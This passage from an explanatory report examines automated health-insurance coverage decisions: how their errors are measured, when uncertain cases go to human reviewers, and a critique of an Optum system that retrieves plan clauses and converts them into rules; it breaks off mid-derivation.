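# Automated decisions on health-insurance coverage: how accurate they are, how they can be checked, and when a person should decide

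## What a coverage decision involves and how its errors are counted

A coverage determination is a decision on whether a health plan pays for a medical service, either for one member or in general. In the United States, the decision-makers are private insurers, the contractors that run employers' plans, and the public programs Medicare (mainly for people over 65) and Medicaid (for people with low incomes). Insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual insurance, received about 496 million claims for 2024 and refused a fifth of them, according to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) by the health-policy research organization KFF.

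Insurers have used software for parts of this work for decades, mostly fixed decision trees that approve routine requests, and have added machine learning more recently. State insurance regulators surveyed 93 insurers in 16 states, and 84 percent reported using AI or machine learning for tasks that include prior authorization, the approval an insurer requires before a patient receives a service (KFF, *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, 2026). The error rate of such systems depends on what they decide and which mistakes are counted.

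### From the doctor's order to the insurer's answer

HL7, the standards body whose data formats American hospitals and insurers use to exchange records, publishes the *Da Vinci* guide to checking a plan's requirements while a doctor is still writing the order. In one of the guide's invented cases, Mrs. Jones, who is 35, has had severe headaches for two weeks, and her doctor starts to order a CT scan of the head. In the background, the doctor's record system sends the order and her insurance details to her insurer's server. Within seconds, the doctor learns that the plan requires prior authorization for this scan and receives the form and a request for supporting documents such as the progress note, all before anyone has judged whether Mrs. Jones needs the scan.

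That judgment starts when the insurer receives the form. A federal rule that binds many insurers requires them to approve the request and state when the approval ends, deny it with a specific reason, or ask for more information, according to *Prior Authorization API* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. The rule allows 72 hours for urgent requests and seven calendar days for the rest, though CMS (2024) exempted insurers on the federal marketplace from those limits. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the median response time for non-urgent requests in 2025 was about one day among the large insurers it covered.

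After the scan, the imaging center sends the insurer a claim, and the insurer decides again, this time on whether to pay and how much. For most private employers' plans, the Department of Labor lists a limit of 15 days for decisions made before care and 30 days for decisions made after it, with extensions in some circumstances. A denial notice must state the specific reasons and cite any plan provision behind them. The patient then has at least 180 days to appeal to a new reviewer, who must give the first decision no weight.

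### Coverage, authorization and medical necessity

Getting a health service approved involves three questions: whether the plan covers that kind of service at all, whether it requires prior authorization, and whether the service is medically necessary, meaning warranted for the patient under the insurer's clinical criteria.

Other patients in the HL7 guide show how these differ. Mrs. Abdallah's doctor thinks she would benefit from nutrition counseling, but the server replies that counseling is not a benefit of her plan, so the plan will not cover it, however strong the medical case. Mrs. Smith has chronic lung disease, and her blood oxygen falls to 84 percent after a five-minute walk. Her plan covers home oxygen, but only if specific tests and documents show that she needs it.

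The data format for these replies, specified in HL7 (2026), has separate fields for coverage, authorization and documentation. The authorization field must be left empty if the plan does not cover the service. Medical necessity has no field of its own, and the closest equivalent is a value reporting that authorization has already been granted.

HL7's *CRD Coverage Information Covered Value Set* (2026) defines four values for the coverage field. In addition to "covered" and "not covered", a server can return "conditional", which means the insurer's server needs more information, such as a more detailed code, or "indeterminate", which means a technical fault or a patient's consent restrictions prevent an evaluation. An AI system that can answer only yes or no cannot classify the last two kinds of case correctly, so it needs a way to refer them to a person.

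Even an answer of "covered" carries "no guarantee of payment" under HL7's definition, because deductibles and plan limits still apply. The federal government's glossary entry *Preauthorization* defines the term as a decision that a service is medically necessary, and likewise warns that such a decision "isn't a promise" that the plan will cover the cost.

Medical necessity, the most disputed of the three, appears to account for a small share of denials after care. It made up 5 percent of the reasons that HealthCare.gov plans gave for denying in-network claims in 2024, according to KFF. Excluded services made up 13 percent, missing authorizations or referrals 9 percent, administrative problems such as duplicate or late claims 25 percent, and "other" reasons 36 percent. One claim can be denied for several reasons, so these are not shares of denied claims. The figures also leave out requests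 that insurers refused before care, when a plan that relies heavily on prior authorization would make most of its medical-necessity denials.

### Procedure codes and plan documents

A request or claim identifies the service by a procedure code. The American Medical Association maintains the CPT codes, which mostly identify services and procedures such as office visits, surgery, imaging and laboratory tests. CPT is the first level of a wider set of codes, HCPCS. The second level covers mainly products and supplies, such as wheelchairs, but also includes ambulance rides. Some codes also need a modifier, a short suffix that can change the payment. For example, "NU" marks equipment as new and "UE" marks it as used.

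A code only names a service. CMS's *Overview of Coding and Classification Systems* states that the existence of a code does not determine whether Medicare covers the item. For a private plan, coverage depends on the plan document, the contract text that lists what the plan covers, excludes and limits.

These documents are long and are not organized by code. UnitedHealthcare's *Certificate of Coverage* (2026) for a Northwestern University plan lists covered services under 50 numbered headings, eight of them for benefits that Illinois law requires. A separate part lists exclusions and limitations under 19 lettered headings. Diabetes services and durable medical equipment have separate headings among the covered services, while foot care, nutrition and medical supplies each have a heading among the exclusions. So the word "diabetes" in a code's description does not reliably identify the governing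 clause, the passage that determines whether the plan covers that code.

A single clause can also concern all three questions. In another 2026 plan document, UnitedHealthcare (2026) lists behavioral treatment for autism as a benefit, requires prior authorization for it, and limits it to programs that meet criteria in California law. Those criteria are in a different section of the document.

An insurer can refuse to pay for a service even when the plan covers its billing code. The patient may have used up the number of visits that the plan allows. The doctor may not have asked for authorization, or the records may not show that the patient meets the criteria. The membership may have lapsed. The code contains none of this information, so a system given only the code and the plan document can determine whether the plan covers a kind of service, but not whether the insurer should pay for it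 in a particular case.

### Where AI enters

AI can search the plan document for the governing clause and apply that clause to a code. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) describes a system that does both and leaves the coverage decision to a human reviewer.

Reading the medical record to see whether a patient meets the clinical criteria is harder. Lenert, Lane and Wehbe (2023), in *Could an artificial intelligence approach to prior authorization be more human?*, argue that fixed rules are probably adequate for simple decisions, such as whether a patient may move on to an expensive second-choice drug. They think rules do badly when the decision depends on a trend in test results or on how earlier treatment went. For these cases, they propose training neural networks to reproduce the consensus of expert panels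 that include patients' representatives, but they report no experiment testing the idea.

The remaining job is to sort requests into those the software settles alone and those that go to a person. According to KFF, hospitals also use AI to prepare claims and assign billing codes, and patients use it to write appeals.

How many people a mistake affects depends on the task. Misreading a patient's chart affects only that patient, but if the software picks the wrong clause for a service's code and the insurer stores the result, the mistake affects every plan member who needs that service.

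### Counting right and wrong answers

To measure errors, researchers compare a system's answers with expert labels, which are the answers qualified people gave for the same cases. Experts also err and disagree, so the error counts are only as reliable as the labels. If each answer is either "covered" or "not covered", the comparison has four possible outcomes. For example, suppose experts say that an invented plan covers 900 of 1,000 procedure codes.

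| | Expert label: covered (900) | Expert label: not covered (100) |
|---|---|---|
| System answers "covered" | 870 correct approvals | 40 wrongful approvals |
| System answers "not covered" | 30 wrongful denials | 60 correct denials |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that match the label, which here is 870 plus 60 out of 1,000, or 93 percent. A program that answered "covered" every time without reading anything would still be 90 percent accurate, because 900 of the codes are covered, but it would find none of the 100 codes that the plan does not cover.

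Precision and recall are calculated for one kind of answer at a time. Precision for "covered" is the share of the system's "covered" answers that are right, here 870 of 910. Recall for "covered" is the share of truly covered codes that the system finds, here 870 of 900. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either of them is low. Computing the same measures for "not covered" gives different results.

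| Measure | Example system | "Covered" every time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.0% | 90.0% |
| Precision for "covered" | 95.6% | 90.0% |
| Recall for "covered" | 96.7% | 100% |
| F1 for "covered" | 0.961 | 0.947 |
| Precision for "not covered" | 66.7% | undefined (no such answers) |
| Recall for "not covered" | 60.0% | 0% |
| F1 for "not covered" | 0.632 | 0 |

On F1 for "covered", a program that approves every code scores 0.947 and the example system scores 0.961. The gap is small because the formula, which for the example system is 2 × 870 ÷ (2 × 870 + 40 + 30), leaves out the 60 correct denials. The lower rows are more informative because they show that one in three of the example system's denials is wrong and that it approves 40 of the 100 codes it should have denied. A published F1 score therefore means little unless the reader knows which answer it refers to and how many of the codes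 were covered.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. If the plan covered only half the codes in a batch, the same system, with the same error rates on covered and uncovered codes, would be about 78 percent accurate instead of 93. But a much larger share of its denials, about 95 percent, would be correct, simply because more of the codes should be denied.

### Scores, thresholds and the automated share

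Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer, usually a number between 0 and 1. An insurer can set a threshold and let the software decide only the cases that reach it. The rest go to a human reviewer, which is called escalation. The fraction of cases decided without a person is the automated share. (Machine-learning papers call that fraction "coverage", which invites confusion when the subject is insurance.) Here are ten invented cases, ordered by score:

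| Case | System's answer | Score | Expert label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | covered | 0.98 | covered |
| 2 | covered | 0.97 | covered |
| 3 | covered | 0.95 | covered |
| 4 | not covered | 0.93 | covered |
| 5 | covered | 0.91 | covered |
| 6 | covered | 0.90 | covered |
| 7 | not covered | 0.80 | not covered |
| 8 | covered | 0.72 | not covered |
| 9 | covered | 0.65 | covered |
| 10 | not covered | 0.55 | covered |

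With no threshold, the system makes three mistakes in the ten cases. At a threshold of 0.90, it decides cases 1 to 6 alone, an automated share of 60 percent, and makes one mistake, the wrongful denial in case 4. The other two mistakes go to a reviewer, who may or may not catch them. Raising the threshold to 0.94 also sends case 4 to the reviewer, but cuts the automated share to 30 percent. Choosing a threshold requires labeled cases and a judgment about how much error is tolerable.

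A system is calibrated when its scores match how often it is right, so that about 93 percent of the answers it scores 0.93 are correct. Not every system is calibrated, so a score of 0.93 may not mean a 93 percent chance of being right. Cases 1 to 6 have an average score of 0.94, and five of the six, or 83 percent, are right. This gap suggests overconfidence, but six cases are too few to establish it, because a perfectly calibrated system with these scores would still get at least one of the six wrong about 31 percent of the time. Checking calibration properly takes hundreds of labeled cases, and more at the high scores, where mistakes are rare.

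The insurer can apply different rules to approvals and denials. If it keeps the threshold at 0.90 but sends every proposed denial to a person, the software decides cases 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, all correctly, and the automated share is 50 percent. Some state laws push insurers toward this arrangement by requiring a clinician for denials based on medical necessity.

### Who bears each kind of error

A wrongful denial first affects the patient, who waits for care, pays for it or goes without, and then the doctor's staff, who have to contest the decision. Cleveland.com's *Prior authorization is a top healthcare burden, KFF poll finds* (2026) reports that about one in five insured adults said denials, delays or changes in care had a major effect on their health or finances. Whoever funds the plan pays for a wrongful approval. That may be an insurer, a public program or an employer, since most workers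 with job-based insurance are in plans that the employer itself funds. Over time, the cost reaches everyone who pays premiums or taxes. Wrongful approvals can also harm patients, who may undergo treatment they did not need or get a bill when the insurer reviews the claim again.

An insurer can find wrongful approvals by auditing what it has paid, but a wrongful denial tends to surface only if somebody appeals. KFF found that HealthCare.gov members appealed fewer than 1 percent of denied claims in 2024. Appeals against refused authorizations often succeed. In 2025 the large insurers that KFF examined reversed 43 percent of the refusals appealed in marketplace plans and 67 percent of those appealed in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare. These percentages are not error rates, because people choose which denials to appeal and some reversals happen because the appeal supplied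 a document missing from the first request.

Lenert and colleagues observe that patients, insurers and doctors want different things from these decisions, and that only appeals and sometimes lawsuits explicitly balance their interests. Accuracy and F1 also strike a balance, though few readers would notice it, because both count a wrongful denial and a wrongful approval as equally bad. In the invented plan, the example system makes 30 wrongful denials and 40 wrongful approvals, while the program that always answers "covered" makes 100 wrongful approvals and no wrongful denials. If a wrongful denial is more than twice as bad as a wrongful approval, the program does less harm than the system, even though the system is 93 percent accurate.

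## The Optum system: finding the clause that governs a procedure code

Pokharel and colleagues at Portland State University and Optum, a health-services company, presented their system in January 2026 at a medical AI program run by AAAI, an association of AI researchers. Optum belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare. The system takes a procedure's code, a short description of it and a plan document. A search model, or retriever, picks out the passages that determine whether the plan covers the procedure. A rule engine then shows which of the plan's conditions the procedure meets.

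### Why searching by topic finds the wrong clause

Ordinary semantic search converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers, and returns the passages closest to the query. In a plan document, the closest passage is often the wrong one. Pokharel and colleagues give the example of a code for starting a patient on an insulin pump. The code resembles passages about diabetes education, nutrition therapy and follow-up visits, none of which determines whether the plan covers the pump. The governing clause is more likely to be in a short paragraph under durable medical equipment or in a rider, an add-on to the main contract. Similarly, codes for wound care resemble text about diabetic foot care, but the governing clause is typically in a section on surgical necessity.

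The conditions on a benefit can be scattered across several parts of a plan, as in a sample subsection on diabetes services that the paper reproduces from a plan document. The subsection lists insulin pumps as a benefit but makes them subject to all the conditions in the durable medical equipment section. It also lists continuous glucose monitors, and two sentences later refers the reader to the prescription drug rider for the benefits that apply to them. A search that returned only this subsection would therefore miss most of the conditions, even though it had found the right disease.

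### Training on the passages that coders chose

To teach a model the difference, the researchers had about 20 certified medical coders work through 172 plan documents. For each code, the coders selected only the passages that decide coverage, and an arbitration process kept their choices consistent. This produced 1.84 million labeled pairs of a code and a passage, and the researchers used about 1.61 million of them for training.

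The retriever is a cross-encoder, a model that processes the query and the passage together. This helps it capture how a phrase such as "limited to" or "not covered" applies to a particular code. Most large search systems process the two separately, which is much faster because they can prepare every document in advance. The slower method is practical here because a plan typically has fewer than 60 subsections under covered services and exclusions, few enough to score them all for every code. The retriever is based on Longformer, a language model designed for long texts, and accepts up to 1,536 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is enough for entire subsections, according to the paper.

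For each passage, the model produces a raw score z, which can be any number. A function called softmax then converts the raw scores of all n passages into shares of a total:

score of passage i = e^zᵢ ÷ (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^zₙ)

The shares are all between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. During training, one passage is the correct answer and all the others from the same plan are wrong answers. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the correct passage's share. It is 0.22 if that passage gets a share of 0.80, 1.66 if it gets 0.19, and 4.61 if it gets 0.01. The loss falls only when share moves from the other passages to the correct one, so the model has to learn what separates the equipment clause from the diabetes passages around it. This suits the insulin pump problem well. The training made the whole system modestly more accurate.

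In use, the retriever keeps passages that score above 0.25, up to five each from the covered services and the exclusions. For each passage, it writes a row with the code, score, section and text. If no passage scores above 0.25 (an empty retrieval), it writes a placeholder row so that later stages have a record that it processed the code.

### Turning clauses into rules

The second stage uses GPT-4.1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, but only for preparation. The researchers first prompt it to describe each code by a set of yes/no attributes, such as `is_surgical` or `is_outpatient`. Each attribute must be answerable from the code's description alone, so the prompt excludes attributes such as `is_covered_under_dme`, which depends on the plan. GPT-4.1 does this once per code, and the system reuses the attributes for every new plan.

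Each plan has its own rules. The system groups the codes by the subsections the retriever found for them, then gives GPT-4.1 each subsection with the attributes of its codes. GPT-4.1 translates the text into rules for PyKnow, a software library for expert systems (programs that apply if-then rules to stated facts). Every rule must end in either "covered" or "not covered".

One published rule sets the result to "covered" and the category to "Virtual Care" if the service is telemedicine, takes place in real time, uses audio and video, is based at home, and is outside a medical facility. Experta's *The Basics*, the manual for a later version of PyKnow, explains that a rule of this kind matches only if every condition is true. So if GPT-4.1 had wrongly marked a home video visit as not home-based, the rule would not have matched, even though the plan's text covers the visit.

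Once the rules exist, checking a code needs no language model, and the same code always gets the same result. However, a rule can use only facts contained in the code's description. The sample diabetes subsection requires a physician to order the training and makes coverage of pumps depend on the patient's medical needs. The rules cannot check either condition, because neither is part of a code's description.

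Overlapping clauses are another difficulty, because plans often list a service as a benefit in one place and restrict it in another. The researchers prompt GPT-4.1 to write rules so that no code matches more than one, but they describe no other safeguard. If a code did match two rules, an engine of this type would run both in turn, according to the Experta manual. The telemedicine rule stores its result in a single field, so a second rule written the same way would overwrite the first result. The reviewer could then see "covered" or "not covered" depending on which rule ran last.

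### What a reviewer can trace

The researchers illustrate the finished system with code S9212. AAPC, an organization for medical coders, defines it in *HCPCS Code for Home management of postpartum hypertension* as a daily charge for managing high blood pressure at home after a birth, including supplies, equipment and pharmacy services. The engine matched S9212 to a rule named `pregnancy_maternity_services` because two of the code's attributes, `is_pregnancy` and `is_maternity`, were true. A reviewer can see the rule and both conditions and compare them with the clause.

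This lets a reviewer question whether `is_pregnancy` is true of this code, since a patient with postpartum hypertension is no longer pregnant. If the plan's maternity clause covers the weeks after birth, the answer hardly matters. If it covers only care during pregnancy, the rule has given the wrong result, and the reviewer can see exactly where it went wrong. Pokharel and colleagues argue that asking a language model directly does not allow this kind of checking and is more likely to produce invented reasons.

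A clause the system missed is much harder to notice. S9212 is also a home service that includes equipment, and a plan may limit home care or equipment in other subsections. If no rule links those limits to the code, the reviewer sees the same two satisfied conditions and no sign that a limit is missing. To find the omission, the reviewer has to open the plan document and do the work the system is supposed to save.

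The output is a fairly good audit record because it contains the passage, its score, the matched conditions and the result. The paper does not mention storing the version of the rules or what the reviewer decided, and an auditor would need both to reconstruct a decision after the plan had changed.

### Testing the 0.25 threshold

The authors write that a system in real use should escalate a case to a human reviewer if no passage scores above 0.25. They do not explain why they chose 0.25 or report how many codes the system retrieved no passage for.

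Because the scores for a code add up to 1, at most three passages can score above the 0.25 threshold. The limit of five passages from each part of the plan therefore never takes effect at this setting. It could remove a passage only if the threshold were below one-sixth (about 0.17), which would allow six passages from one part to pass.

Three invented codes show what the threshold does. Each is scored against a plan with 50 subsections.

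| | Raw scores | Softmax scores | Passages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code A: one governing clause | one at 5.28, 49 at 0 | 0.80 for the clause, 0.004 for each of the others | 1 |
| Code B: five relevant clauses | five at 5.28, 45 at 0 | 0.19 for each relevant clause, 0.001 for each of the others | 0 |
| Code C: no relevant clause | one at −3, 49 at −6 | 0.29 for the highest, 0.014 for each of the others | 1 |

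The system works as intended for Code A. The governing clause gets 0.80, and the other 49 passages share the remaining 0.20, so none of them can pass.

The retriever returns no clauses for code B, even though code B has more evidence than code A. Each of its five clauses has the same raw score as code A's single clause, 5.28, but the five share the total. Something like this could happen with an insulin pump if the diabetes subsection, the equipment section, a limit on replacements, an authorization clause and an exclusion all applied to it. The retriever would keep two equally strong clauses, which would each score 0.45, or three, which would each score 0.31. With four, each would score 0.24, and it would keep none.

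Better training would not fix this. Suppose five clauses together decide coverage, and each is labeled the correct passage equally often in the training examples. The average loss is then lowest when the model gives each clause a score of 0.20, so a perfectly trained model would still return nothing. The coders could select several passages for a code, but the published loss allows only one correct passage, and the paper does not explain how the researchers reconciled the two. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) describes this single-answer setup as common and introduces losses that accept several correct passages. Those losses might fit the coders' labels better, but if the scores had to add up to 1, the clauses would still divide that total.

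Code C has the opposite problem. Nothing in the plan governs it, and all 50 raw scores are low, but one passage's raw score is 3 higher than the rest. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so this lead gives the passage a score of 0.29. The passage goes on to the next stage as if it were a governing clause, and the empty-retrieval check does not send the case to a person. If all 50 raw scores had been equal, each passage would have scored 0.02 and the retrieval would correctly have been empty.

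The length of the plan also affects the result. A clause whose raw score is 2 higher than all the others gets a softmax score of 0.28 in a plan with 20 subsections and 0.13 in a plan with 50. The retriever would keep the clause in the short plan and discard it in the long one, even if the wording and raw scores were identical. *Not All Relevance Scores are Equal* (2021) describes the same weakness in search systems generally, where adding documents lowers the softmax score of every document already there.

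### Why the model cannot answer "none of these"

The result for Code C is predictable from the training. The loss requires a correct passage in every example, so the model is never trained on a code that no passage governs. The software has the same requirement. According to Hugging Face's *Longformer*, the documentation for the model type that the researchers used, each training label must be the number of one of the choices. Developers can add "none of these" as an extra choice, but Pokharel and colleagues don't describe doing so.

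Training with a correct passage in every example also leaves the overall level of the raw scores undetermined. Adding 10 to every raw score for a code changes neither the softmax scores nor the loss. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) describes this property of the softmax loss and warns that the scores can be arbitrarily far from the right values even when the order is good. So a developer could not fix the check just by setting a threshold on the raw scores, because training does not push them down when nothing in the plan applies.

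To rank passages, a model therefore only has to put them in the right order within one plan, but to decide whether a person should look at the case, it needs scores that mean the same thing for every code. *Score × Decoder* (2026) draws this distinction for language models choosing whether to answer a question. *Improving Calibration in Deep Metric Learning With Cross-Example Softmax* (2020) makes the similar point that search can return the few highest-scoring documents when the right one is known to exist, while a threshold is useful when it may not. The Optum retriever was trained on the assumption that the right passage exists, but the escalation rule uses its scores in cases where it may not.

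Adding a "none" choice helps, but it creates another threshold problem, which is when the model should choose "none." *Seeing the Options* (2026) tested a model that chooses among visual options or answers that none is right. After its main training, the model chose "none" in only 34 to 43 percent of the cases where that was correct. A further training stage raised this to between 77 and 79 percent, but much of the rise came from a shift in the cutoff. At matched cutoffs, the stage added less than two points. Across saved versions of the model from one training run, the rate ranged from 27 to 94 percent, while accuracy at ranking the options stayed between 90 and 93 percent. An insurer that checked only ranking accuracy after an update would have missed a large change in how many cases went to a person.

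### What an empty retrieval means

A service may be covered even when the retrieval is empty. As code B shows, this can happen when five clauses all say the service is covered. It can also happen when the model fails to recognize the governing clause, perhaps because the code's description is vague or the plan uses unusual wording.

The clause may also be somewhere the retriever does not search. It searches the sections on covered services and on exclusions and limitations, but the sample diabetes subsection refers readers to a separate drug rider. UnitedHealthcare's *Sample Medical Policy MA SHOP Choice EPO 2025* (2025) also spreads benefits across documents, telling members that the certificate "and the other Policy documents" together describe them. Unless someone adds the rider to the searchable text, the retriever cannot find a clause in it at any threshold.

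Even when a plan does not mention a service, a general clause on surgery or hospital care may cover it. Another plan may exclude everything it does not list. That exclusion is then the governing clause, and a reviewer should be able to cite it in the denial. An empty retrieval is therefore closest to HL7's "indeterminate", a result that needs follow-up.

The placeholder row barely helps the reviewer tell these situations apart. Passing on the highest-scoring passages, even those below the threshold, would help a lot. Five passages at 0.19 suggest that the plan deals with the service in several places, while 50 passages at 0.02 suggest that the search found nothing.

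Instead of applying a threshold to each passage, the retriever could keep the highest-scoring passages until their scores added up to 0.90. For code B, it would then keep all five relevant clauses. For code C, it would keep 44 of the 50 subsections, which would be useless as a search result but would make it obvious that the model had found no clear answer.

### Scoring each passage separately

A more thorough repair would be to train the model to classify, yes or no, whether each passage governs the code. The scores would no longer have to add up to 1. All five clauses for code B could score 0.90, and all 50 passages for code C could score 0.05. An empty retrieval would then mean that the model gave every passage a low probability of governing the code, which is the meaning the escalation rule relies on. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives* shows that the loss for such yes/no training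 is lowest when each score equals the actual chance that the passage is relevant.

Recent evidence on this approach comes from general web and scientific search, not from insurance. In *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers*, Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer (2026) trained two models with both a ranking loss and a yes/no loss. The smaller model had an average gap of 0.11 between its scores and the actual share of relevant passages, compared with 0.24 for a published ranking model built on the same base. The published model was trained on different data, so the yes/no loss may not explain the whole improvement. Both new models ranked passages about as well as the best alternatives built on the same bases.

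Calibrated yes/no scores can also be added up to estimate how many passages are relevant. Softmax scores always sum to 1, whether the plan has five relevant clauses or none. Dinzinger and colleagues found that the yes/no models' estimates were off by about 7 passages per query on average, compared with 12 for the published model. Always guessing the median would have given an average error of 8.6, so the estimates were still rough.

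The same experiments show that correcting scores after training can fail when the number of relevant passages per query changes. The researchers fitted a standard correction formula on queries with about one relevant passage each, then tested it on queries with many. The corrected scores were far too low, and for one published model, F1 at a fixed cutoff of 0.5 fell from 0.51 to 0.06. Calibrating the Optum retriever on codes with a single governing clause could fail in the same way on codes with several, so the test cases would need to include codes with one clause, several clauses and none.

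### Leaving the decision to a person

Pokharel and colleagues state that their system "does not make coverage determinations" and that human reviewers keep full authority over them. If a reviewer reads the plan for every code, a bad retrieval wastes time but need not cause a wrong decision. Still, the rules output "covered" or "not covered", and the researchers evaluate the system by comparing those answers with human determinations. They did not test whether reviewers who see the answers catch the wrong ones. That question matters most for codes like C, where the system presents an irrelevant clause as if it governed the case.

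As described in the paper, the rule engine compares a code's attributes with the plan's rules, which come from clauses the retriever found for any code. A code for which the retriever found no clauses could therefore still match a rule written for other codes and be marked "covered" or "not covered". To prevent this, an insurer would have to check for the placeholder row and send the case to a reviewer before the rule engine runs.

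## The Optum system's error rates

Pokharel and colleagues tested the system on seven plan documents kept out of the retriever's training. They ran the same 814 procedure codes through each plan, for a total of 5,698 decisions, and compared the results with human determinations. As a baseline, they gave GPT-4.1 each code with the entire plan document and asked it to answer directly. They also had three language models answer from the retrieved passages without using rules.

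| What gives the answer | What it works from | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Whole plan document | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Rules | Passages from a retriever without the coders' training | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Rules | Passages from the trained retriever | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4.1 | Passages from the trained retriever | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5-mini | Passages from the trained retriever | 0.94 | 0.96 |
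| o3 | Passages from the trained retriever | 0.94 | 0.96 |

At these accuracies, the rules with the trained retriever got about 741 of the 5,698 decisions wrong, and GPT-5-mini got about 342 wrong.

The table lists GPT-4.1 both with and without the retriever, which helps to separate the effects of each part of the system. GPT-4.1 was 82 percent accurate with the whole document and 92 percent accurate with the retrieved passages. When it turned those passages into rules and the rules determined the answers, accuracy was 87 percent, so using rules lost about half of the retriever's ten-point gain. In exchange, an insurer gets answers that take little computing to repeat and that a reviewer can trace.

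### Differences between plans

The averages hide a good deal of variation. These are the accuracies for each plan:

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 | Plan 5 | Plan 6 | Plan 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, whole document | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Rules, untrained retriever | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Rules, trained retriever | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

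With the trained retriever, the rules' accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 and their F1 from 0.90 to 0.96. Pokharel and colleagues write that this version "consistently outperforms" the other two, but it did worst of the three on plan 1, where it made about 50 more mistakes than GPT-4.1 did with the whole document. It also did slightly worse on plan 2 than the rules with the untrained retriever. The authors don't discuss what was different about these plans.

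The 5,698 decisions come from only seven plans, which is a small sample. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented dataset of 700 measurements from 10 people. If the measurements are treated as independent, the 95 percent interval for accuracy is 0.83 to 0.88. If the calculation accounts for their coming from only 10 people, the interval widens to 0.68 to 0.92.

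The 814 decisions for each plan are not independent, because they all depend on the same document and the same set of rules. If they were, the accuracy of 0.87 would be uncertain by about one percentage point either way. Calculating from the seven plan scores instead gives an interval of roughly 0.83 to 0.91. The rules' average lead over GPT-4.1 given the whole document is about 4 points, with an interval from −2 to 11, so seven plans are too few to be confident that the lead would hold for other plans.

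### Newer models

OpenAI plans to shut down o3 and GPT-5-mini on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. It recommends models from its GPT-6 family as replacements. Rules that GPT-4.1 has already written will still work, because they run without it. After GPT-4.1 shuts down, a different model would have to write the rules for any new plan, and the published error rates would not apply to those rules.

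The Optum test uses internal data, so outside researchers cannot rerun it with current models. The closest newer figures come from *InsClaimBench* (2026), a set of 3,780 synthetic insurance claims from researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities. On the medical claims, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol decided correctly whether to pay in 73.5 percent of cases, the best result of six models. Human experts were right in 96.8 percent of a sample that covered all claim types, including car and property insurance. The medical claims require a model to establish what happened to a person as well as what the policy covers, so GPT-5.6 Sol's lower score doesn't mean it would do worse than GPT-5-mini on Optum's codes. The score does suggest that a newer model would still make errors in the harder parts of an insurer's work.

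### The two headline claims

In their abstract, Pokharel and colleagues claim a 44 percent reduction in inference cost (the cost of running the system) "alongside a 4.5% improvement in F1 score." The published tables suggest that these two figures are comparisons with different alternatives, although the abstract reads as if the alternative were the same.

The F1 gain of 4.5 percent is over GPT-4.1 with the whole document, because the rules' score of 0.93 is 4.5 percent higher than GPT-4.1's 0.89. This figure is a little high, since the seven printed F1 scores average 0.929 for the rules and 0.897 for GPT-4.1, a gain of about 3.5 percent.

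The authors don't show how they calculated the 44 percent cost saving in the abstract, but it appears to come from a comparison with GPT-5-mini answering from retrieved passages. They put the cost of running 11,000 codes through the rules at $22 and the cost of training the retriever at $2,680 (48 hours on eight rented H100 processors). The total of $2,702 is 44 percent less than their $4,840 figure for GPT-5-mini, and no other alternative in the table gives that percentage. Against GPT-4.1 with the whole document, at $38,720, the saving would be 93 percent.

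If this reconstruction is right, the abstract combines a gain over one alternative with a saving over another. GPT-5-mini with retrieved passages had an F1 of 0.96, so it was more accurate than the cheaper rules. The cost comparison is also uneven, because GPT-5-mini needed the trained retriever too, but its $4,840 cost excludes the $2,680 spent on training the retriever. Including that amount would raise the rules' saving to 64 percent.

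The larger difficulty is that the reported costs per code for GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1 exceed the most that a single call could cost. Pokharel and colleagues give GPT-5-mini's cost as $440 per 1,000 codes, or 44 cents each. OpenAI's *GPT-5 mini* page lists a price of $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. A single call can use at most 400,000 tokens, of which up to 128,000 can be output, so the most expensive call would cost about 32 cents. The reported cost for GPT-4.1 with the whole document is $3.52 per code, while the most expensive call would cost about $2.30 under the limits and prices on OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* page. Pokharel and colleagues quote the same prices per token but don't report how many tokens or calls each code took. Repeated calls might explain the difference, as might a total that covers all seven plans.

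At the 0.25 threshold, the retriever passes on at most three passages, or about 4,600 tokens. If GPT-5-mini processed all of them and produced 2,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, a rough estimate of the cost is half a cent per code, or about $57 for 11,000 codes. The rules would then save an insurer around $35 on each plan but, at the accuracies in the test, make about 770 more mistakes. Few insurers would accept that many more mistakes to save $35, so the reason to use the rules would have to be traceability.

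The published costs also leave out pay for the 20 or so coders who labeled the passages, and don't list the cost of GPT-4.1's preparatory work separately. The labeling cost is shared, because every system that uses the trained retriever depends on the labels.

### How many denials were right?

An insurer would want to know how often the system refuses a code that the plan covers. Pokharel and colleagues report only accuracy and F1, not the counts needed to calculate that rate, but the two scores together give some information about those counts.

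Suppose that "covered" is the positive class, meaning the answer for which the authors calculated precision and recall. Let a be accuracy and f be F1, and measure everything as a share of all cases. Errors of both kinds then add up to 1 − a, and the formula for F1 is:

f = 2 × correct approvals ÷ (2 × correct approvals + 1 − a)

Solving this for the correct approvals gives:

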